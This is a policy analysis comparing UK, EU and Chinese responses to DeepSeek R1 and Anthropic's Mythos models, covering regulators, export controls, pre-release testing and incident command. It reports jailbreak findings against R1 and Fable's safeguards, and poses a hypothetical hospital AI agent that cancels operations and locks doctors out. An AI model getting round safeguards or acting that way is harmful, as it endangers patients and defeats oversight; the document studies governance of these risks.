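Sheehan reports that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities. That could make it one of the few Chinese bodies able to judge whether a model would be dangerous if an attacker used it.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles the law enforcement side of AI regulation. Its cybersecurity bureau, the 11th Bureau, supervises the "graded protection" system, which requires companies to classify their networks by how much harm a breach would do and protect them accordingly. Asia Society finds that the ministry is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems and the risks of deploying them. The ministry's work overlaps with the CAC's.

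The police can therefore press a developer to secure the servers that store its models. It is much less clear whether they could stop the developer from releasing a model on the grounds that it writes effective malware, because an obligation to protect a network is different from an obligation to make a safe product.

Even less is known about the intelligence service. It has not published which models it tests, whether it has access to them before release, or whether it shares its results with the CAC. It may also have conflicting motives. If tests showed that a model could find flaws in widely used software, a regulator would want the flaws repaired, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep some of them secret for use in its own operations. The US National Security Agency has the same conflict because it both defends and attacks networks.

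The armed forces have a separate channel for information about frontier AI. Since 2018, teams under the Central Military Commission, which commands the military, have searched cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen for commercial technology with military uses. These teams can pass information about frontier AI to military leaders, but their main purpose is to find technology rather than to protect the public from it.

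Experts close to the security establishment discuss catastrophic risk in public. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a specialist at a leading national security think tank warned about humans losing control of AI. Such warnings show that these experts are familiar with the idea, but not what either ministry has been ordered to do. Asia Society says of the whole Chinese system that "ownership remains blurred", which is especially true of the security apparatus, its least visible part.

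### Does the doctrine help or hinder?

Optimists can point to a steady change in what China's leaders say about AI. In 2018 the Politburo wanted AI to be safe and controllable. In 2024 the Party promised oversight, in 2025 Xi asked for emergency systems, and in 2026 he spoke of loss of control. The comprehensive national security concept probably made this change easier, because its supporters could present AI as another field the Party had to protect. The concept also gives scholars a respectable way to discuss disasters. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that China should prepare for an AI "Chernobyl accident" by setting safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and building in backups.

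Sceptics can argue that both the doctrine and the rules put political security first. The CAC's compulsory tests mostly concern political content and discrimination, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The word "controllable" can mislead too, since DigiChina notes that Chinese officials also use it to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. In this last sense, a chip can be "controllable" because no foreign government can cut off the supply.

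The pursuit of self-reliance could discourage caution even more. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Party wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, as a capability that no other country controls. If so, leaders would be reluctant to delay a Chinese laboratory that was catching up with American ones. Others think that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan partly supports both views, because it calls for "exploring pathways" to AGI but devotes far more attention to practical uses. An essay on national security described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) raised safety and self-reliance together, listing the growing dangers of AI next to attempts by advanced countries to stop others from catching up.

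The sceptics have the stronger case on the rules that exist today, but it does not follow that a party preoccupied with its own power will ignore catastrophic risk. An AI system that nobody can switch off would threaten the Party's control as well as people's lives, so the political security doctrine gives leaders a self-interested reason to take loss of control seriously. It gives them much less reason to worry about a downloadable Chinese model that helps a terrorist on another continent.

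Xi's security doctrine would be hardest to apply to a Chinese model that was about to overtake its American rivals but had just failed a test for biological misuse. The doctrine supports withholding the model to protect the public, but also supports releasing it to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. China's leaders have not published a rule for choosing between these goals or said who would report the test result to them.

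## How the UK, the EU and China responded to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, giving China a model that could compete with the best American ones. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates its reasoning as about equal to that of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said it had needed far less money and computing power than its American rivals, though the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the training of V3, the base model it developed into R1. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $589 billion in market value in one day (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026).

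### The app and the download

People could use R1 through DeepSeek's app and website, or download its weights and run it themselves. DeepSeek stores in China whatever users type into the app, but it can also watch for misuse, correct faults and close accounts. A clinic that runs the downloaded model on its own server sends nothing to China. However, if a criminal gang downloads the model, DeepSeek cannot see what the gang does with it or take it back.

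Responsibility for R1's risks is hard to assign because AISI, the AI Office and the CAC work mainly through companies, and even a cooperative developer can do little about copies of the model that others have downloaded.

### Europe's privacy regulators act first

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

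The Garante gave its reasons in *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in, so the Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service there and that EU law applied. It found that the privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a clear legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek also stored data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU. All these breaches concern the app rather than what R1 could help somebody do.

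Other countries followed within about two weeks. Christakis and Raj describe inquiries in Ireland, France, Greece, Croatia, the Netherlands, Poland and Germany, official warnings in Luxembourg and Lithuania, and complaints from consumer groups in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. Some of these actions had no visible result. A year later, for example, Ireland's regulator had still not published anything about the answers to its questions.

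On 11 February the national authorities met as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025) record that they widened their ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement and made it the forum for coordinating on DeepSeek. They also set up a quick response team for urgent cases, but each authority can still act alone. One authority said someone needed to clarify how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

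Berlin's data protection commissioner went furthest, asking DeepSeek in May to either remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did not comply, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores. Christakis doubts that the rules on data transfers were the right legal ground, because under EU guidance a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not legally "transferring" it. The Garante avoided this problem by relying on the duty to keep data secure.

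DeepSeek responded to some of this pressure by adding a section for European users to its privacy policy in February 2025 and appointing an EU representative in late May, but Italy's ban was still in force a year after it began. South Korea's regulator got a faster result. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions without their consent to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February at the regulator's request and restored it on 28 April after agreeing to make changes. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement. EU data protection law also allows heavy fines, so the contrast suggests that companies consider how likely a regulator is to use its powers as well as how strong those powers are.

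### Why the AI Office had little to enforce

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect about six months after R1's release, and the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. R1 also appears to have been well below the computing threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

V3, the base model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the active number as 37 billion. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens reported in *LLMs4All*, the usual formula gives:

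6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This estimate of V3's training compute is about a third of the 10^25 threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

DeepSeek's chip time supports the lower estimate. The company reports using 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million in total. At that total, the estimate implies that each chip did about 340 trillion operations a second, well within the capacity of the Nvidia H800 chips it used. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 also counts towards the threshold, but it would have had to use twice as much computation as V3 to reach it.

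The EU's AI Act presumes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model poses systemic risk because the computation used to train it exceeds the Act's threshold. V3 took less than a tenth as much computation and falls below the threshold, although DeepSeek's own tests found V3's base model better than Meta's at mathematics, programming and working in several languages.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier soon acknowledged that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He also said that many other models were probably above the threshold. Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, because the first calls for a lower number and the second for a higher one. Designating individual models for their capabilities would be a better answer, and Pinsent Masons thought it highly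 likely that the Commission would consider this for a mainstream app like DeepSeek. There is no public sign that the Commission has designated R1. In April 2026 it had still not committed to updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the EU AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that European officials told the American think tank they feared a race to the bottom, in which companies would skip basic safeguards to release similar models quickly. These are press and think-tank accounts of officials' concerns, and the AI Office took no publicly known formal action.

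In April 2025 Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that platforms which built DeepSeek's models into their services could break the Digital Services Act, because the models' built-in censorship conflicts with the freedom of expression that the law protects. The law does not cover a model on its own, according to MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025). Her warning therefore did not apply to people who simply downloaded R1.

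### DeepSeek's newer models under the AI Act

The AI Act's duties have applied to new DeepSeek models on the EU market since August 2025. An open licence can exempt a developer from much of the required documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk. R1 came out earlier, so it does not have to comply until August 2027, when few people may still be using it.

The rules matter more for V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10^24 operations or slightly more. V4-Pro would have reached the threshold at 34 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also trained separate versions for different subjects and then combined their abilities in one model. If that took 6 percent or more of the total computation, V4-Pro exceeds the threshold. It probably does, though only DeepSeek has the exact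 figures. There is no public sign that the company has notified the Commission.

The threshold is quickly becoming less useful. V4.1-Flash, a later model, uses at most 16 billion parameters at a time, about a third as many as V4-Pro, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs as well as V4-Pro's. A model with 16 billion active parameters would have to train on more than 100 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the EU wants to supervise such models for systemic risk, the Commission will have to designate them one by one.

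DeepSeek may have begun preparing to comply with European rules. Its English model card for V4 describes the "technical means required for the model to be integrated" into AI systems, which is very close to the wording of the Act's documentation requirements. This wording is not evidence that the company has assessed the model's dangers.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek received any of the AI Office's formal requests in August 2026, because Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv reports that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required form on training data or had ignored informal questions. Mätzler, the lawyer who described those requests, founded Prighter, which DeepSeek names as its European data protection contact. This does not show that DeepSeek received a request, because Prighter has other clients.

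If DeepSeek broke the Act, the Commission could fine it or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. DeepSeek could then block European users and take down its official download page, but people who already had the weights would keep them.

### Britain warns users

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, was the British government's main voice on DeepSeek. He told The News Agents podcast in late January 2025 that the model had censorship built in, and that people needed to make their own choices because the government had not had time to understand it fully. The government warned users about the risks to their data but did not ban the service, according to a headline published alongside *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says* (Foo, 2025). The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, could have investigated DeepSeek as its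 European counterparts did, but it imposed no ban like Italy's.

Christakis and Raj list Australia, Canada, Japan and four EU members among the countries that banned DeepSeek from government devices, but they do not list Britain. The Cabinet Office had already limited government devices to apps on an approved list in March 2023, when it banned TikTok from them. Officials would therefore have needed approval to install DeepSeek's app, and ministers did not have to make a public decision about a Chinese company. However, the list does not by itself stop officials from opening DeepSeek's website.

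Security advice was also general. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre had told people not to put sensitive information into public chatbots, which applied to DeepSeek as much as to ChatGPT. This advice is sensible for privacy and espionage, but it doesn't address attackers who use the downloaded model to write malware.

Testing R1 was a job for the UK's AISI, which could do so without DeepSeek's permission. AISI may well have tested the model privately, but it is not known to have published a test that names R1.

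CAISI, the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI found that an updated version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The same information from the British government several months earlier would have helped British companies that were considering R1.

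AISI has been more open about DeepSeek's later work, including V4-Pro's performance on cyber tasks, but ministers still have no power to make the company strengthen its safeguards.

### China's leaders embrace the company

China's leaders publicly treated DeepSeek as a national success. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, to a meeting on 20 January 2025 about the government's annual work report. On 17 February Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies, and state television showed him among better-known guests such as Jack Ma of Alibaba.

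Official adoption was just as fast. In early February the industry ministry, MIIT, announced that all three big state telecoms operators had connected DeepSeek's models to their services. The same month, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, used 70 "AI employees" that ran on DeepSeek for some of its paperwork. By the end of the year DeepSeek had 89 percent of the Chinese market, according to Microsoft research cited by Christakis and Raj.

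Reports of restrictions on staff are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported in March that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening people who wanted to invest. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how far the state, rather than the company, was responsible for the passport rule. If the reports are accurate, the authorities wanted to keep the company's know-how in China. Holding passports could not reduce risks from the model itself, because its weights were already public.

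The CAC's filing rules covered some uses of R1 and not others:

| Use of R1 | Did it need a CAC filing? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own public chatbot | Yes |
| A Chinese company's public chatbot that runs its own copy | Yes |
| A district government's internal tool | Probably not |
| The release of the weights for anyone to download | No |
| A copy that somebody runs abroad | No |

Many of the new official uses were therefore probably outside the system, even though a mistake in a government office or hospital can do more harm than one in a casual chat. Kyle and Virkkunen both treated R1's refusals on sensitive subjects as a fault, but in public chatbots those refusals were roughly what the CAC wanted.

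The leadership's enthusiasm probably made it harder to raise other objections. A provincial official could safely ask DeepSeek to fix an answer about Chinese history, but one who wanted to delay its models because they might help someone make a pathogen would have had no clear rule to cite, and would have been holding up a company whose founder had just met Xi.

The CAC has since discussed the dangers of open models in its safety frameworks, but those frameworks are not binding. China's new export controls on AI could eventually give the commerce ministry a say over which model weights leave the country, although their main aim, like that of the travel limits, may be to protect Chinese technology.

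### The risk that nobody took up

All three governments dealt with some of the risks from R1 in its first months, mostly those of the app:

| Risk | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | National data protection authorities, through orders and inquiries | The government, through a warning to users | The CAC is responsible, but took no known action over R1 |
| Censorship | Virkkunen, through a warning to platforms | Kyle, in an interview | The CAC, which requires it |
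| Espionage | Some member states, through device bans; the AI Office, through monitoring | The Cabinet Office, through its list of approved apps | Unnamed authorities, through the reported travel limits |
| Dangerous capabilities | The AI Office, through monitoring | AISI, with no known published test | No body, as far as is known |

Nobody took responsibility for what people might do with a downloaded copy of R1 after removing its safeguards. AISI and the AI Office could assess that risk, but no body in the UK, the EU or China had set binding limits on it. Nor could any of them make DeepSeek withhold the weights because of it, except perhaps the Chinese leadership, which was celebrating the release. If a gang had used R1 to attack a hospital in Milan, the police and the Italian cyber agency would have responded. The Garante's ban would have been irrelevant, and no minister or regulator would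 have had to explain why the model was available.

R1 may not have been dangerous enough to justify further action by the three governments. Models of early 2025 gave attackers much less help than those of 2026, and privacy breaches were already happening while catastrophic misuse was hypothetical. But governments had not established this before the weights became public, and they could not have reversed the release if they had later found R1 more dangerous.

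CEPS wants the EU to place duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. It notes that R1's weights stayed freely available on these platforms after Italy banned the app, and that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found R1 highly susceptible to jailbreaks. Berlin's experience with Apple and Google suggests that such duties would have to be binding. Even then, a platform could remove a dangerous model only after somebody had identified it, and thousands of people might already have copies. The duties would therefore work best if a capable tester examined the strongest models before or very soon after their release and the platforms had to act on the results.

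## How the UK, the EU and China responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than most people can, so it decided against a general release and shared the model only with a limited set of partners for defensive work. Most governments could not get access to Mythos, whereas DeepSeek had let anyone download R1, and governments could not stop it spreading.

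### Mythos and Fable

Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme, used Mythos to look for flaws in important software and repair them before attackers had a similar model. According to The Decoder, in April Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as the core members and gave access to another 40 unnamed organisations. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* puts the later total at about 200 organisations, including NATO.

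On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic lifted the relevant filters from Mythos 5 and offered it only to vetted partners. The risk from Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on how well its filters worked.

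### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results within a week of the April announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

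The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network and never properly reached the machinery. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence that Mythos could attack a small, badly protected organisation by itself, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a large bank with a security team.

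AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep logs. This advice is probably right, because simple precautions block many of the attacks that a model can automate. But it leaves the work to the possible victims, and a council could not replace 15-year-old computers in the few weeks before the next model arrived.

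AISI also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch. Anthropic's system card covers AISI's tests of the model's cyber abilities, safeguards and behaviour, and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

### Washington cuts off access

On the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

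The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its description is accurate, the order was an extreme response. The company also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

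In late June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed dozens of trusted companies and partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. At first, Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations.

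In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Cybersecurity News, 2026). CNBC's sources said the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could join Glasswing, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

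The order made no published exception for foreign government testers, so it applied to British and European officials as well as ordinary customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety efforts worldwide. But the order also took Mythos off the market within hours, which no British or European body had done with any frontier model.

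### The question in the House of Lords

Mythos and Fable were still offline when the Lords discussed them on 16 June. The minister began with AISI's success in getting access to both models before their release, which only a handful of organisations had. A peer objected that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could give people access to dangerous information, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch.

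According to the Lords record for 16 June, the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and said it had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators. She said basic precautions would generally make such models less effective, and that each sector's regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks. She did not confirm or deny the weaknesses, and did not take up the proposal for a new power.

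Another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the flaw that worried the US government. The minister replied that AISI had great relationships with developers and gave them feedback, but did not say whether anyone had asked about the fix.

The peer's account of AISI's findings may be consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic said AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It accepted that narrower weaknesses existed and planned to catch people who used them, partly by keeping customers' data for 30 days. If AISI found only narrow weaknesses, the release may have been reasonable. But Anthropic alone decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the minister did not have to defend that decision. The sector regulators she mentioned cannot make Anthropic improve its filters.

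### Europe's five-month wait

In April, EU bodies had almost no information about Mythos. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the code of practice but did not tell journalists whether the two had discussed the model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU had little say because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to ask that ENISA be given access to Mythos. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that talks with Anthropic had not yet secured access. Anthropic had declined to attend, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that by 11 May OpenAI was offering the Commission its own new cyber model through George Osborne, an OpenAI executive and former British chancellor.

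Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. That weekend Anthropic told them it would let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely, including how much access the American company would have to EU systems (heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

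The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. That was five months after the first announcement and about 100 days after the offer. The export controls lasted 18 of those days, so they cannot explain the whole delay, although the need for American approval may have slowed access for longer. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, which suggests that a willing company can arrange access quickly.

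ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, and in September it did not have the newer version 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither side had said which configuration ENISA was testing. Testing a version with stronger filters could make the underlying model look safer than it is.

### Why ENISA and not the AI Office?

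The most likely reason is that Anthropic was offering a place in Glasswing, a programme for defenders. ENISA fitted because it helps organisations protect their networks. The AI Office supervises Anthropic, and in May it could not yet compel the company to hand anything over.

The Commission has since divided responsibility between the two bodies in much the same way. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for a secure platform, run by ENISA and the Commission's research centre, to test how well models find and repair flaws. The platform is due by the end of 2026 and is not meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. A separate evaluation centre will help the AI Office do that from 2027.

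ENISA's work on Mythos may help a hospital protect itself without showing the AI Office whether Anthropic has broken the law. If ENISA found a serious fault, it could warn Anthropic and the Commission, but only the Commission could order a remedy. ENISA got access through a voluntary agreement, not through the AI Act's testing power, so The Next Web overstated the Act's role when it presented the testing as an early example of the Act at work.

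The August powers improved the Commission's position, since it could now demand access instead of asking for it. The release of Fable 5 also helped, because Anthropic can hardly argue that the model behind Mythos 5 is outside the European market when it sells the same weights there as Fable, through an Irish subsidiary. In May the Commission's spokesperson had promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers began, and ENISA had access less than six weeks after they took effect. The timing suggests that the powers helped, but Anthropic had made its offer in June, before they took effect, and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration".

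These powers would be less useful if the US imposed another export ban. Anthropic would then have to break either American or European law. The Commission could fine it or remove Fable from the European market, but neither would give the AI Office a model to test. To prepare for this, the Commission wants to produce a "blueprint" for access to advanced models, also due by the end of 2026. It would include a plan for what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access, but it will be non-binding guidance. CEPS complained in June that the EU was waiting for access to a model that threatened its own infrastructure, and that Washington could block that access overnight.

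### Mythos 5.1 and Britain's lost access

Britain had been ahead of the EU for months but lost part of that lead in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI beforehand, although similar American organisations had received it (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

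Bloomberg reported in October that Anthropic had not shared "its Mythos model" with AISI, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). This presumably means version 5.1, because AISI had tested the earlier versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models has no section on AISI, whereas the June card had four. Anthropic therefore almost certainly released version 5.1 without an AISI test, and it did not publicly explain why.

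Anthropic may not have made the decision entirely on its own. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so letting American officials test first did not necessarily rule out British testing.

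On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access, which his policy depended on. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring such tests would help if Anthropic preferred not to share a model, but much less if the US government had forbidden the company to share it, because Britain could then only keep the model out of its own market.

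Some peers want Britain to depend less on American models. In the June debate, Lord Tarassenko proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions". The minister offered to look at the idea but preferred to invest in parts of the industry that other countries need, such as new kinds of chip. A modest British model could keep some public services running during another American ban, but AISI could not use it to find out what the next model like Mythos can do.

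Britain can do more about its own defences. In October Narayan set up a task force to protect government systems from attacks that use AI, after two pilot projects found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. But the pilots used frontier AI, so even this work may depend on foreign developers.

### What is known about China

It is unclear what the CAC, MIIT and the two security ministries did about Mythos. Anthropic and the news reports on Glasswing do not name any Chinese body among the model's testers. Chinese officials may still have studied it, since the Ministry of State Security, for example, would have no reason to announce that it was doing so.

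The CAC's filing rules did not apply to Mythos, because Anthropic offered it by invitation, mostly to American organisations. If criminals had used Mythos against a Chinese bank, the CAC would have had no test results and no developer within its jurisdiction. In this respect, its position was similar to the AI Office's in April.

China will have more responsibility when one of its own developers matches Mythos. In the summer, AISI found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, although it may take longer because Mythos was so far ahead of the earlier trend. The CAC's content tests would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of such a model.

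The American export controls may also have made Chinese models more attractive. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models would be a good back-up for some purposes, especially if users could download them, because no foreign government can switch off a copy on a customer's own computer.

### Time, law and action

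| | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | AISI published results within a week | No known access | Not known |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | AISI tested it before release | ENISA was testing it by 10 September | Not known |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No AISI test before release, according to press reports | ENISA did not have it in September | Not known |
| Legal basis for access | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement; since 2 August the Commission can also demand access | None apparent, because Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the Chinese public |
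| Main action | Test results, security advice and talks with Washington | Negotiations, an action plan and ENISA's tests | Not known |

AISI got access to Mythos months before the EU did, although it had no legal powers. The Decoder attributes this mainly to expertise, since AISI had the staff and good relations with companies, while the EU had no body that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. That explanation fits April well, when the Commission could not have compelled Anthropic to provide access anyway, but not September, when AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 even though it was no less expert.

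Early access also gave Britain more knowledge than control. AISI could warn companies about Mythos two months before Fable reached the public, which gave them time to repair their systems. But Anthropic decided when to release Fable, and the US government decided when to withdraw it and when to let it return.

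## Who takes charge when an AI incident is under way

Early tests, such as AISI's of Mythos, give organisations time to prepare. But once an AI system is doing damage, someone has to take charge within hours, usually before anyone understands what went wrong.

Suppose 14 hospitals in three regions use the same AI agent to schedule operations and manage staff accounts. A software supplier built it on a leading developer's model. At 6 a.m. on a Monday, the agent starts cancelling operations and locking doctors out of patient records. The logs show that the commands came from the agent. A criminal with a stolen password could have instructed it to do this, or it could have malfunctioned, and investigators cannot tell which until Tuesday.

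Each hospital can disconnect the agent and go back to paper. The supplier can stop the agent everywhere, and the developer can close the supplier's account or take the whole model offline. The government has to decide who keeps the hospitals running and who deals with the agent.

### Britain starts with the service that failed

If an AI incident disrupted hospitals in England, the health department would lead the response, because the UK Government normally gives an emergency to the department responsible for the affected service. The government's 2023 list of lead departments puts cyber attacks and major software failures under one heading, so the health department could start work without knowing the cause. The Welsh Government would lead the response for hospitals in Wales.

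The UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025), the manual for managing crises in central government, describes three levels of response. Local services handle most emergencies themselves. In larger ones, the lead department gathers the facts, coordinates the others, informs the public and answers to Parliament. The most serious go to COBR, a crisis committee of ministers named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on whether to call a meeting. Reasons to call one include effects that spread across several sectors, or a rare event that "differs substantially from existing planning assumptions".

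The cause matters more for the second job. The Home Office leads on most terrorist attacks in Great Britain. It also leads if someone deliberately releases a pathogen, whereas the health department deals with a natural outbreak. The 2023 list has no entry for AI. If the agent acted on its own, no department would have the standing job of finding out whether it had spread and getting the developer to stop it.

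The Cabinet Office would then fill in as lead, and AISI's move there makes this fallback more useful than it was a year ago. But the manual's example of an unclear lead is a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder, a change everyone can see. If an AI failure is unexplained, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office could each reasonably wait for the investigators before taking charge. A once-secret government review had already concluded that the lead department model needs a refresh, according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*.

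### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the evening of Thursday 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an incident and took several online services down. On Friday it confirmed only a "cyber incident", as Martin reported in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* (2026). The DWP was working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

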